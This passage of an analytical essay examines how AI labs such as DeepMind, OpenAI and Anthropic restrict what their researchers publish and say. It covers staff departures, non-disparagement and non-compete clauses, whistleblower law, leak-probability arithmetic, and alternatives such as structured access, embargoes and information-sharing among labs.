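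#### Pay, morale and defence contracts

The five current and former DeepMind staff who discussed the departures with Nolan mentioned cash offers from rivals, frustration at Google's position in the race, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. They didn't list publication rules, although a former engineer complained about the shift from research to products.

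Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed three release dates in a few months, and that one engineer had long been working 60 hours a week. Google paid some people large bonuses to stay. A spokesperson said that talent moved regularly between technology companies.

Researchers also wanted more computing power. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* cites a CNBC report that many were frustrated by limited access to Google's own chips, which the company also sells to competitors such as Anthropic. Semafor's *DeepMind chief Demis Hassabis says Google's still winning AI talent* calls access to the same chips one of the industry's most compelling recruiting tools. Both accounts could be true if Google has more chips than almost anyone but serves customers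 before its own researchers. Semafor also argues that a famous researcher's departure often hurts a lab's publicity more than its work.

Google's defence work drove some people away too. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's AI safety team, resigned in June and said the deal had prompted his decision. Objections to defence work might explain some moves to Anthropic, which had refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but they can't explain moves to OpenAI, which signed a deal similar to Google's.

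#### Where the leavers went

Three in five of the people who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki compiled its data joined companies that also keep much of their research secret (25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI). Meta was tightening its publication rules during that year. This suggests that many of them didn't leave mainly to publish. Some of those who chose Anthropic may have wanted to publish safety research, as Carlini did, but Zeki's figures don't separate them from people who went there to build models.

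The growth of OpenAI and Anthropic also shows that a lab can recruit very quickly while withholding its most valuable work. This doesn't rule out Zeki's explanation, because Anthropic's recruits could know about its limits on publishing before they joined, while many of DeepMind's couldn't. Valuable shares may have made up for the secrecy, in which case Anthropic and OpenAI could find their rules harder to sustain if the shares lose value.

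Specialists in language models and in systems that combine text with images made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind but 15.6% of its new hires. Zeki calls this a net loss, but it is a loss of share and probably not of numbers. At two hires per departure, 100 leavers would include about 19 such specialists and 200 recruits about 31. The difference is consistent with Zeki's explanation, since the embargo covers strategic papers on generative AI, which is these specialists' field, and DeepMind gained ground in robotics and in machine learning for science. But they are also the people rivals most want to hire, and the pressure to catch up fell on Gemini, which could also explain the difference.

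Researchers can want scientific freedom without wanting to publish. Dean left Google in August 2026 to found a start-up with several colleagues. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that he indicated leaving a public company would give him more room to pursue scientific discoveries, even when that wasn't in the company's purely financial interest. He had announced Google's 2023 rule, so he probably didn't leave because he objected to it.

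A fairer test would compare researchers inside DeepMind who do similar work and could get similar offers elsewhere. If, for example, 20% of those whose papers the lab had delayed or refused left within a year, against 12% of the others, the rules might account for the extra eight points. Even this could mislead, because a lab is most likely to hold back its most valuable ideas, and rivals are most eager to hire the people who had them. Only DeepMind has the records to make the comparison.

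### Responses that are documented and responses that are only predicted

The best-documented response is to complain. Scientists at DeepMind and Meta took their objections to journalists, usually anonymously, and thousands of people signed an open letter defending Timnit Gebru.

Evasion is much harder to observe, since people who get round a rule have good reason not to announce it. Carlini described it only in general terms, as he was leaving. The three employees OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 were accused of sharing confidential information, not of publishing a paper without approval.

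Some researchers have left their labs over limits on publishing, but the evidence is strong in only a few cases. Carlini gave these limits as his main reason. They were one reason among several for Brundage and at least one of OpenAI's economists, and may have been a minor one for LeCun. Nobody knows whether they were a reason for the hundreds of people behind Zeki's ratio.

So far, mass resignation over publishing rules and collective refusal to work under them are only predictions. DeepMind staff in London showed that they can organise when they launched a union bid in May 2026, the first formal attempt at a leading AI lab. But their campaign grew out of Google's 2025 decision to drop a public promise not to build AI for weapons, and the Pentagon deal finally prompted them to act.

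What researchers say they would do is a poor guide to how they would respond to publication restrictions. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. More than 580 Google employees signed a letter of protest after the Pentagon deal, but Nolan describes only one resignation over it, Turner's. The comparison is loose, because the deal wasn't a decision to build such weapons, threatening to resign is easier than resigning, and others may have left quietly. Still, if so few people resign over a Pentagon deal, few would probably resign over a six-month delay to a paper.

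Researchers may also respond in ways that leave no public record. They could decide not to propose papers, choose subjects that reviewers won't mind, put less effort into work that nobody outside will see, or not apply to the lab at all. These responses could harm a lab more than a few resignations would, but its managers might not notice them for years.

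## Can a lab's leadership control what its staff publish?

An AI lab's leaders can stop most papers from coming out, but they can't be sure of keeping a discovery secret, and strict rules may lose them staff. A much stronger claim, that DeepMind's chief executive couldn't have stopped his researchers from publishing dangerous work even if he had tried, rests only on one person's memory of a private conversation.

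### A disputed remark about DeepMind

In a 2021 essay, Jessica Taylor wrote that while she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), she suggested persuading people at DeepMind to take the dangers of AI seriously. She wrote that MIRI's leaders, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, called this naive and told her that DeepMind wouldn't stop dangerous research even if it had good reasons to.

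Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he didn't remember saying this and that it didn't sound like him, though his memory for such things was poor. He suggested that somebody might instead have said that DeepMind had hired many people who would protest strongly if they had to publish less, because of their career incentives and what they expected when they joined. Or somebody might have said that Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, might not be able to restrain Google's chief executive.

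Taylor replied that the conversation took place at a research retreat. She believed Soares had told the group that Hassabis said he couldn't stop DeepMind's researchers from publishing dangerous work, even if he tried. Yudkowsky accepted that this could have happened and said he wouldn't be surprised if others there confirmed it.

The claim about Hassabis is therefore third-hand, since it rests on Taylor's memory, years later, of Soares's account of something Hassabis may have said. Yudkowsky had never worked at DeepMind and was guessing at what someone might have said, so his point about careers and expectations isn't testimony either. But he gave a reason why a lab's leaders might lack control, and readers can check that reason against later events, regardless of who thought of it.

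### Ownership, review and garden leave

An employer normally owns what its researchers produce at work. In Britain the employer owns the copyright in a paper that someone writes as part of their job, unless they have agreed otherwise, and American law has a similar rule. Universities have traditionally let academics keep control of their papers, but a company doesn't have to. Copyright covers only the wording, so a researcher who left could describe the same method in different words. Labs therefore also rely on non-disclosure agreements and trade-secret law to protect the idea itself.

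Labs enforce this ownership through pre-publication review, which requires staff to get approval before they submit a paper. Leaders can also use a need-to-know rule so that fewer people have anything to disclose, as OpenAI reportedly did with its research on breaking encryption. Researchers can still post files online without permission, but these measures work because most people want to keep their jobs and a company can often find out who posted a file.

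Google's monitoring of its staff could detect file sharing in January 2021, but according to Google, the files had already left the company by the time it acted. A few weeks after Timnit Gebru's departure, it locked Margaret Mitchell, who had led the Ethical AI team with her, out of its corporate network. Fortune's *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher* (2021) quoted Google's explanation that its systems had detected an account sharing thousands of files with several outside accounts. Mitchell had publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru, and Google dismissed her the following month.

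DeepMind also restricts where people can work after they resign. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) reported that the lab used non-competes, which are agreements not to join a rival for a set period, and that some senior researchers had to take a year of paid garden leave. Google replied that it used non-competes selectively and that its contracts were in line with market standards. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that somebody from the lab contacted him every week "in despair" about the rules. He was not a neutral observer, since some of these people were also asking him for a job.

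After a year of garden leave, much of what a researcher knows may be out of date, so the leave protects secrets even if she is willing to share them. It also makes leaving less attractive. One former employee asked who would want to hire someone who couldn't start for a year.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and dismissals

Labs have also tried to control what people say about them after leaving. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and forbade them to mention the promise. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance, refused to sign. He said the equity at stake made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

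Sam Altman apologised, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the threat. But Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within about a week of the first report, OpenAI released its former employees from the promise, except where the company had made the same promise to them.

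A threat like this can silence people even if the company never carries it out. Suppose a former employee has $2 million in shares and thinks there is a 5% chance that OpenAI would take them if she criticised it. By her estimate, speaking out would cost her $100,000 on average, and she might gain nothing from it herself. She also couldn't test that estimate without risking the shares.

By September 2026, people at OpenAI and Anthropic were criticising their employers quite freely. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both, resigned from Anthropic and warned that the leading labs were endangering everyone by racing to build more powerful models. An OpenAI researcher wrote on X that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but "very happy" that he was allowed to say so.

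A few weeks later the Wall Street Journal named this researcher as one of three people OpenAI had dismissed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). OpenAI didn't confirm any names, but said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

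OpenAI's statement didn't describe the information. It could have been hazardous, commercially valuable, or something outsiders needed to judge a model's safety, and the dismissals would look quite different in each case. OpenAI's stated reason was the handling of information, not the researchers' opinions. But all three people named by the Journal had recently posted about AI safety, so colleagues who noticed the timing may have become more careful about expressing opinions as well as handling information.

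### The protest at DeepMind

DeepMind's dispute began in October 2026, when Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned over Google's contracts with the Pentagon and Israel. She objected to current military contracts, not to a future AI catastrophe, according to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. She then told the BBC that her contract forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life, and that she had decided to ignore the ban.

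Liguori had been ready to lose her job over her activism, but she told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that the risk of "being sued by Google is different". Unlike dismissal, a non-disparagement agreement can threaten someone who has already resigned, especially if the former employer could pay lawyers for years.

After Liguori spoke out, other British employees checked their own contracts and found similar terms. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) reports that The Washington Post saw one contract in which the ban on criticism had no end date. Dozens of people joined an internal discussion, and some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*. Two current employees, who spoke anonymously because they feared the consequences, told the Post that such terms made it harder to warn the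 public about AI.

A Google executive told British staff that the company doesn't enforce its ban on criticism by former employees. Google also said it encourages open discussion of safety and gives staff internal channels for raising concerns. It had removed the ban from new hires' contracts but left existing contracts unchanged, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Google hasn't disclosed how many people are still subject to the old terms, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026).

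The protesters wanted Google to delete the clause from the old contracts too. As Spider's Web pointed out, promising not to use a clause doesn't remove it. A future manager might not honor the promise, and a former employee who had relied on it might have to defend herself in court to find out whether it protected her. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes one employee who argued that if Google couldn't enforce the clause, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people".

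The clause's ban on criticism is separate from the duty to keep secrets, although The A.V. Club called the clause an NDA. Removing the ban would therefore do little to spread hazardous methods. It would mainly make it safer to share protective results, such as evidence that one of Google's models is more dangerous than the company admits. A former employee would still have to be careful about confidential details.

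### What the law protects

A lab's power to enforce a contract depends on the law where the researcher works. California doesn't enforce non-competes, and in 2023 it extended its ban to agreements signed elsewhere. British courts can enforce a non-compete if they consider it reasonable. TechRepublic reported that some of DeepMind's researchers in Britain were thinking of moving to California for this reason.

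California's rule lets people change jobs quickly, but not take their employer's secrets with them. In 2020 an American judge sentenced Anthony Levandowski, who had worked on Google's self-driving cars before joining Uber, to 18 months in prison for stealing a trade secret. President Trump later pardoned him. Most cases are less clear, because courts generally let people use their ordinary skills in a new job, and an engineer can't forget what she learned about training large models. It can be hard to separate her skills from her old employer's secrets.

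Whistleblower law protects some disclosures that a contract forbids. Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 covers workers who reasonably believe they are acting in the public interest and revealing certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, including risks to someone's health or safety. Any part of a contract that would prevent such a disclosure is void, and Radar Digital notes that the protection continues after workers leave. The protection doesn't cover every public criticism.

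The conditions are also easier to meet if the worker goes to her employer or a regulator than if she goes to a newspaper. She is protected in talking to a journalist only if she is not acting for personal gain and, usually, has already raised the problem or has good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. A researcher with no legal training might well keep quiet rather than risk her savings on her own reading of these conditions.

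California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in September 2025, forbids developers of the most capable AI models to punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company who can investigate. The danger must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The act protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so a mathematician at the same lab who found the evidence by chance might not qualify. She might have some protection under California's general whistleblower law if she reported a crime or another breach of the law.

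Legal protection for reporting a danger does not give researchers a right to publish. An employee who tells a regulator that her lab's new model can find ways into hospital computers may be strongly protected, but she probably has no protection if she posts the model's instructions for doing so. Leaders therefore have less legal power to suppress a warning than a dangerous method, which is roughly what the public would want. The law offers little protection for publishing the many results in between, such as a paper that explains a weakness in enough detail for other labs to fix it.

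### Departures and parent companies

Researchers take their knowledge with them when they leave, and replacing them can be very expensive. Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, left Google in 2021 with Daniel de Freitas after the company declined to release their chatbot, and the two founded a rival, Character.ai. In 2024 Google brought them back in a deal that paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.ai's technology, according to Fortune (2026). Shazeer left again in June 2026. Days later John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, announced he was joining Anthropic.

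These departures hurt Google, but they don't necessarily make anything public. A researcher who moves from one secretive lab to another may help the new lab rediscover a method, and then neither lab publishes it. Departures therefore threaten a lab's commercial lead more than its ability to keep a hazardous method away from criminals. The main danger to the public is that each additional lab with the method has more staff who could leak it.

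Staff can also act together without leaving. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union members who voted at DeepMind backed the union's bid to represent staff there. They wanted to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using Google's AI. A union could make similar demands about publishing, but only union members were included in the vote, so it doesn't show how many other researchers would join.

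DeepMind's leaders also have to answer to Google. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* says that Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google on condition that nothing like the Pentagon deal would happen. DeepMind later tried to negotiate more independence, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Alex Turner, the safety researcher who resigned over the deal, writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he sent Hassabis a proposal, which Hassabis passed to senior policy staff. Nothing had come of it when Google signed the deal, which senior management had insisted Google wouldn't do.

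In August 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that Koray Kavukcuoglu would take over DeepMind and Hassabis would become chief scientist of the parent company, Alphabet, according to the 94040 newsletter's *Google* (2026). An agreement with Hassabis about publishing might not have lasted after that change.

A parent company can therefore overrule a lab's leaders, either by forbidding a paper they would have published or by releasing a product they would rather have kept secret. For example, Jeff Dean introduced Google's rule of putting products ahead of papers before his team merged with DeepMind. Yudkowsky's second suggestion, that Hassabis might be unable to restrain Google, seems at least as relevant to these events as his suggestion about researchers' careers.

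### How many people can keep a secret?

A lab can lose a secret even if nearly everyone who knows it behaves well. In 2016 Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the unilateralist's curse, which arises when several well-meaning people can each take an action alone and each has to judge whether it would do more good than harm. The person with the most favourable opinion acts first, so the group acts too often.

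Suppose five researchers know about a method that would do more harm than good if anyone published it. Each has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would be good. If they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.84^5, or about 42%, which leaves about a 58% chance that at least one of them publishes.

The same arithmetic applies to any kind of leak. If each of *n* people independently discloses a secret with probability *p*, the probability that nobody discloses it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, that probability is 90% for 10 people and 61% for 50.

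| Chance that each person discloses | 10 people know | 50 people know | 200 people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | Under 1% |

The best argument for a need-to-know rule is that a secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. If each staff member has a 1% chance of disclosing a secret, telling 10 of them leaves about a 90% chance that it stays secret. Telling 50 and making each one five times more reliable raises that only to about 90.5%, and is much harder than telling fewer people. But the people who know a secret are also the people who can check whether it is really dangerous, find a fix and object to a bad decision. A group of 10 chosen by management might keep an embarrassing safety problem just as quiet as a hazardous method.

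Nobody has measured *p* at an AI lab, and it surely varies with the secret. Mark Chen's internal instruction about cryptography reached the press quickly, while the methods behind findings that employees hinted at online are still not public. Employees also don't decide independently whether to talk. If colleagues discuss a secret and nearly always reach the same conclusion, a large group can keep it better than the table suggests. But once they agree that the public should know, management may face 50 people who are all willing to talk.

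Leaders also can't prevent outsiders from making the same discovery. Suppose there is a 25% chance that another group finds the method within a year. Even with no leaks, the secret has a 75% chance of lasting that long. If 50 insiders each have a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance falls to about 45% (0.61 × 0.75). Cutting the number of insiders to 10 raises the chance to about 68%, and further restrictions on staff can add at most seven percentage points.

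Pre-publication review can hold back too many papers, because the most worried reviewer may be able to block a harmless or useful one. Even then, a single person can still bypass the review and publish.

### Can leaders restrict publication, and at what cost?

DeepMind's later history is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that leaders cannot restrict what their researchers publish. The lab tightened its rules in stages, up to the six-month embargo, and kept them even though researchers complained and Nicholas Carlini left. Many of the researchers had joined when they could reasonably expect to publish, and according to Yudkowsky's argument, resistance should be strongest in that situation.

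The strong claim, if Hassabis made it as Taylor remembered, could have been roughly true of DeepMind in the mid-2010s and false by 2023. In the mid-2010s DeepMind attracted researchers largely through its papers and had no chatbot to protect. A publishing ban might have driven away people it couldn't replace. By 2023 ChatGPT had given Google a strong commercial reason to be secretive, and Google's managers had more power than Hassabis did alone.

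No leader can guarantee that a determined employee won't post something online, and Carlini pushed papers through despite DeepMind's rules. But he was a well-known scientist with other job offers. His success doesn't show that a junior researcher could defy her employer and publish a method for making a weapon, or that she would want to. Most machine-learning researchers in the 2019 survey supported some form of pre-publication review, so leaders who restrict a paper because it is hazardous can probably expect more cooperation than those who restrict a paper to protect a product.

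The weaker claim, that leaders can restrict publication but only with some harm to the lab, is much more plausible, since almost every workplace rule upsets some staff. It matters only if the harm is large enough to change what a lab does. Carlini's departure shows that DeepMind suffered some harm, but Zeki Data's figures can't show whether it was large.

Suppose a broad embargo leads 20 extra researchers to leave each year, and replacing each costs $5 million. The embargo then costs the lab $100 million a year. If the lab expects to earn an extra $300 million by keeping its methods from rivals, it will accept the departures, even though some of the staff's complaints may be justified.

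Suppose a narrower rule blocks only hazardous papers, and two researchers leave because of it, costing the lab $10 million. Publishing those papers would cause $300 million of damage, nearly all of it to strangers, but the lab would lose only $5 million through lawsuits and bad publicity. A lab that counted only its own money would publish, even though the narrow rule costs a tenth as much as the embargo. These figures are invented, and many leaders care about harm to strangers, but the example shows why staff pressure could weaken a restriction that protects the public while leaving a profitable one in place.

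Staff have had more visible success in changing rules about criticism. OpenAI abandoned its exit agreements within about a week of the first news report, and Google promised not to enforce its lifetime ban. Breese credits Liguori with helping to bring about Google's change. However, Google had already altered its contracts for new hires by the time the Post reported the protest, and it isn't clear what prompted that. Both companies' rules looked bad in public and brought them little benefit. DeepMind's embargo also looked bad to many researchers, but it protects ideas that could be worth a great deal to a competitor, and DeepMind hasn't announced plans to drop it.

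## Which arrangements could contain hazards without burying research?

A good arrangement for hazardous research keeps the dangerous part away from attackers, lets the researcher take credit, and gets the finding to the people who need it. Blocking a paper may achieve the first goal, but not the other two. Several arrangements do better, though most help defenders more than they help the researcher's career.

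### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) followed two years of meetings with researchers and companies. It makes six recommendations to three groups:

- Individual researchers should report more in their papers, including what the work adds, how it could cause harm and how much computing power it took. They should also make discussion of possible harm a normal part of research.
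- Research leaders should review possible harm earlier in a project, and praise people who point it out.
- Conferences and journals should have reviewers check how carefully authors have thought about harm. They should also send risky papers to a separate panel of experts from several fields.

Only the separate panel could keep a method from attackers. It could ask authors to cut some details, publish in stages, or give the code only to vetted people. The other recommendations mainly help people notice a hazard sooner. The Partnership on AI also warned against judging a paper only by the dangers its authors describe, because authors would then describe fewer.

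The recommendations do little to protect researchers' credit for their work. Researchers may keep quiet about a risk because they fear a rival will publish first while a review holds up their paper, and praise from a manager wouldn't make up for that. A quick way to clear low-risk papers, which the Partnership on AI suggests elsewhere, would help more.

The white paper also raises the idea that authors should disclose any edits their company made, but doesn't explain how anyone would enforce this. Under such a rule, readers in 2020 would have known that Google had influenced the wording of its researchers' papers.

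Researchers disagreed about review from the start. At a 2019 dinner that the Partnership on AI held with OpenAI, guests played the review panel of an imaginary company and decided whether to publish an advance in, for example, generating video or finding software flaws. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, reports a short survey of 20 AI researchers after the dinner. One group thought openness was still best in almost all cases, another thought review before publication might be useful, and a third preferred sharing within trusted groups. But they agreed that if the field did restrict publication, it should standardise the rules rather than let each organisation design its own.

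A sample of twenty people is too small to represent the whole field, and Leibowicz and colleagues called it unscientific. Still, even someone who dislikes review has a good reason to want common rules. The Partnership on AI imagines a talented young researcher joining a lab without a review process because publishing everything is better for her career, and a competitor launching a similar system while a more careful lab is still working on safeguards. Common rules would remove both of these advantages for labs that are less careful, but the leading labs don't have such rules.

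### Structured access

OpenAI used structured access for GPT-3, which let customers use the model without having a copy. Methods are harder to control this way because a company can end a customer's access to a model but can't take back what readers have learned from a paper. A Microsoft project addressed this problem by keeping the most dangerous data and code separate from the paper.

The project began in late 2023 and examined how companies that make DNA to order screen for sequences that could produce something dangerous, such as the poison ricin. Microsoft's researchers used AI tools to redesign dangerous proteins, then tested on computers whether the screening software still recognised them, and found that it missed some versions.

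According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the researchers worked confidentially with outside partners for ten months to study the weakness and develop fixes. They published the work in the journal *Science* in October 2025, after the fixes were in wide use. The sensitive data and code went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit. Applicants must give their name, employer and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides who gets access. Successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms. The non-profit can release material more widely when the risk falls. Microsoft gave it an endowment to keep the system running.

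This arrangement does well on all three counts. The researchers got a paper in a leading journal, and the DNA companies got the fix before the public knew about the weakness. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists staff from two of these companies, Integrated DNA Technologies and Twist Bioscience, among the contributors. An attacker can learn from the paper that the trick once worked, but not get the most dangerous material without deceiving the committee. (Most of this is Microsoft's own account, and it doesn't say how many applications the committee has refused.)

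Conditions were unusually favourable, though, because the researchers knew which companies needed the fix, a fix was possible, and Microsoft had no obvious commercial reason to keep the finding from them. A lab that found a cheaper way to train models would have such a reason, because the people who most want the method are its competitors. Access checks may also shut out good researchers who have no well-known employer to vouch for them.

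NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes a similar system for AI tools used in biology, with levels of risk, criteria for legitimate users and ways to verify who they are. It points out that managed access also allows oversight of how people use a tool. A lab loses this oversight when it posts the tool online.

### Embargoes and early warnings

A researcher may lose credit for her idea because of an embargo. If, for example, another group has a 25% chance each year of publishing the same result, the chance that it publishes first is about 13% during a six-month embargo and about 44% during a two-year one. The Next Web noted that DeepMind's restrictions could give other researchers more of the attention. The lab's restraint also protects people only until a rival publishes the whole method.

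A lab can at least announce the release date in advance, which commits it to publishing and lets defenders know how long they have. But a fix may not be ready by then. A more flexible rule would set a date for reconsidering the paper and require the lab to publish it then unless someone can name a remaining danger. Managers would have to justify secrecy again at each review, although a determined manager could probably always name some danger.

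Several guests at the 2019 dinner doubted that a company could keep a large advance quiet for long, because news might leak. Leibowicz and colleagues concluded that it may be more realistic to think about how to delay research, and what defenders could do in the meantime, than how to prevent its publication. A delay achieves little if nobody uses it to prepare a defence.

Coordinated disclosure gives defenders that time, but the lab has to know whom to warn. The Partnership on AI gives the example of realistic fake video, which no single company can fix. A lab could tell researchers who build detectors, but anyone can claim to be one, and a lab that turns people away may face accusations of gatekeeping. Even asking around to find the right people can reveal that the technology exists.

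### Sharing among labs

Labs can also tell one another about a hazard without telling the public. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit, runs a scheme for this. In testimony, its director, Chris Meserole (2026), listed its six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a March 2025 agreement among members to share information about flaws in models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons. The agreement is well suited to methods for getting past a model's safeguards, because members can use the information to repair their own models. When Anthropic published several such methods, the Forum helped notify researchers at other firms. Anthropic's researchers could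 therefore get public credit and still warn other firms effectively.

A year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security flaws, collections of methods for bypassing safeguards, and improved safety protocols. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell whether members share most of their findings or very few. *On closed-door AI safety research* had criticized the public description of the agreement because it didn't seem to cover methods for making models safer or explain how binding the agreement was. The mention of safety protocols partly answers the first criticism, but the agreement is still voluntary.

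Universities and developers outside the Forum, such as DeepSeek, may need the same information. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) also describes companies briefing governments voluntarily, and wants clearer protections for those that do share. However, wider sharing makes leaks more likely. If each of the six members told ten people about a hazard, and each person had a 1% chance of disclosing it, the chance of it staying secret would be about 55%, compared with 90% if only ten people at one company knew.

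The Forum's announcements don't mention credit for individual researchers. Researchers would benefit from having their names on shared findings, because the members include many of the companies most likely to hire them. Their employers may prefer to leave the names off for the same reason.

### Outside review and a right of appeal

An outside panel could check whether a lab is exaggerating a danger. The Partnership on AI proposed a pool of experts, including security specialists, social scientists and ethicists, who would advise on difficult cases under non-disclosure agreements. It also encouraged the field to consider an advisory body like the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. That board once recommended removing parts of some bird flu research but changed its mind after seeing a revised manuscript, so it is unclear whether anyone would have followed its original advice.

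*On closed-door AI safety research* suggests audits in which outsiders confidentially review all of a lab's safety research and certify that the lab meets a basic standard of openness. Auditors could compare how the lab treats flattering and unflattering papers.

An author whose paper is refused would still need a way to challenge the decision. A lab could be required to write down the harm it fears, let the author reply, and ask a panel of outside experts to decide whether the danger is real. Companies might accept this more readily if the panel ruled only on hazard and left decisions about trade secrets to them. A company that lost could still refuse to publish for commercial reasons, but it would have to say so.

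Such a panel would probably lean towards secrecy, since people would blame it for a paper that helped a poisoner but would seldom notice one that was never published. It would also have to decide appeals quickly, because an appeal that took six months would delay a paper for as long as DeepMind's embargo.

The table compares these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Does it contain the hazard? | Does the researcher get credit? | Do those who need the finding get it? |
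|---|---|---|---|
| Structured access | Fairly well for models, data and code; less well for ideas | Yes, if there is a public paper | Yes, if they pass the checks |
| Embargo with an end date | Until it ends or someone else publishes | Late, if a rival doesn't publish first | Late, unless the lab also warns them |
| Coordinated disclosure | Until full publication, while defenders prepare | Usually late | Yes, if the lab can identify them |
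| Sharing among labs | Depends on how many people know | Little, without a public paper | Only those inside the group |
| Outside review with appeal | Depends on the panel's judgement | Yes, if the author wins and the company then publishes | As above |

### Replacing lost credit

A lab can give researchers some credit without publishing their work. Shevlane found that company labs sometimes consider publications when deciding on promotions. A lab that withholds a researcher's paper and then promotes someone with more publications penalises her twice. It could instead ask internal reviewers to judge the withheld paper, and count it towards promotion as if it were public. This would require almost no resources, but it would help the researcher only while she stayed at the lab.

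To prove later that she had the idea first, she could use a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a completely different string. She posts the string on a public site that records the date and keeps the paper secret. When she releases the paper, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the strings match.

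A hash proves that the paper existed, but not that it was any good. A researcher could post hashes of ten guesses and later reveal only the correct one. Posting a hash also shows when the lab had something to hide. The Partnership on AI suggests sending the paper instead to a trusted party, such as a journal, which avoids this problem because the journal can confirm the date later.

It also sketches a way to get secret work judged independently. A researcher tells a conference that she may want to delay publication, and its reviewers assess the paper as usual. If they accept it, the conference holds it until an agreed date, and she adds it to a log of delayed papers that she can show to employers. This would be much more useful to a job applicant than a hash. But the reviewers would learn about the hazard, the conference might refuse to wait, and her non-disclosure agreement would have to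 let her share the log.

A manager could also write a reference that describes her secret work without explaining it, for example by saying she led a project that halved the cost of training. A rival might still learn from this what is possible. The lab has a reason to keep the letter vague, since a good one would make her easier for rivals to hire away. When she joins, she would be wise to get a written promise of a proper reference.

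Promotion is the only one of these substitutes with evidence of use, and Shevlane was describing ordinary publications, not secret ones. The Partnership on AI presented the hashes, deposits and logs as rough ideas that would probably need the whole community to cooperate. It isn't publicly known whether any leading lab has adopted them, or whether any lab promises references for secret work. Even if one did, other researchers would mostly cite whoever published first.

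### Deciding before the work starts

A lab can avoid some disappointment by deciding before a project begins whether it will be public. A researcher who knows that one project will stay secret can ask for a second that she can publish, and she won't spend two years on a paper she can't release. The guests at the 2019 dinner also saw a safety advantage, because a risky project is easier to change while researchers are still designing it.

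Conjecture, a start-up that works on AI alignment, adopted a version of this. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* requires staff to mark every internal project as secret, private or public. They may share secret projects only with selected individuals and private ones only with selected groups. Anyone can propose changing a project's label, but every member of the project has to agree before it becomes public. As with DeepMind's reviewers, each extra person with a veto makes publication less likely.

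DeepMind (2022) said that a committee of researchers, ethicists, security experts and others met every two weeks to evaluate projects and collaborations as well as papers. The committee may therefore have caught some hazards early, but evaluating a project doesn't guarantee that its researchers can publish.

Whittlestone and Ovadya compare early risk assessment to the ethics boards that approve medical experiments, but warn that it is harder in AI because so much of the research produces general methods. Some projects will turn out more or less dangerous than they looked, so a lab has to be able to change a project's status after seeing the results. But if it can do so for any reason, a researcher whose project was initially cleared for publication still can't count on publishing it. The lab could promise at the start to withhold such a project only if the work reveals a specific hazard,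 and let her appeal if she thinks the hazard is an excuse.
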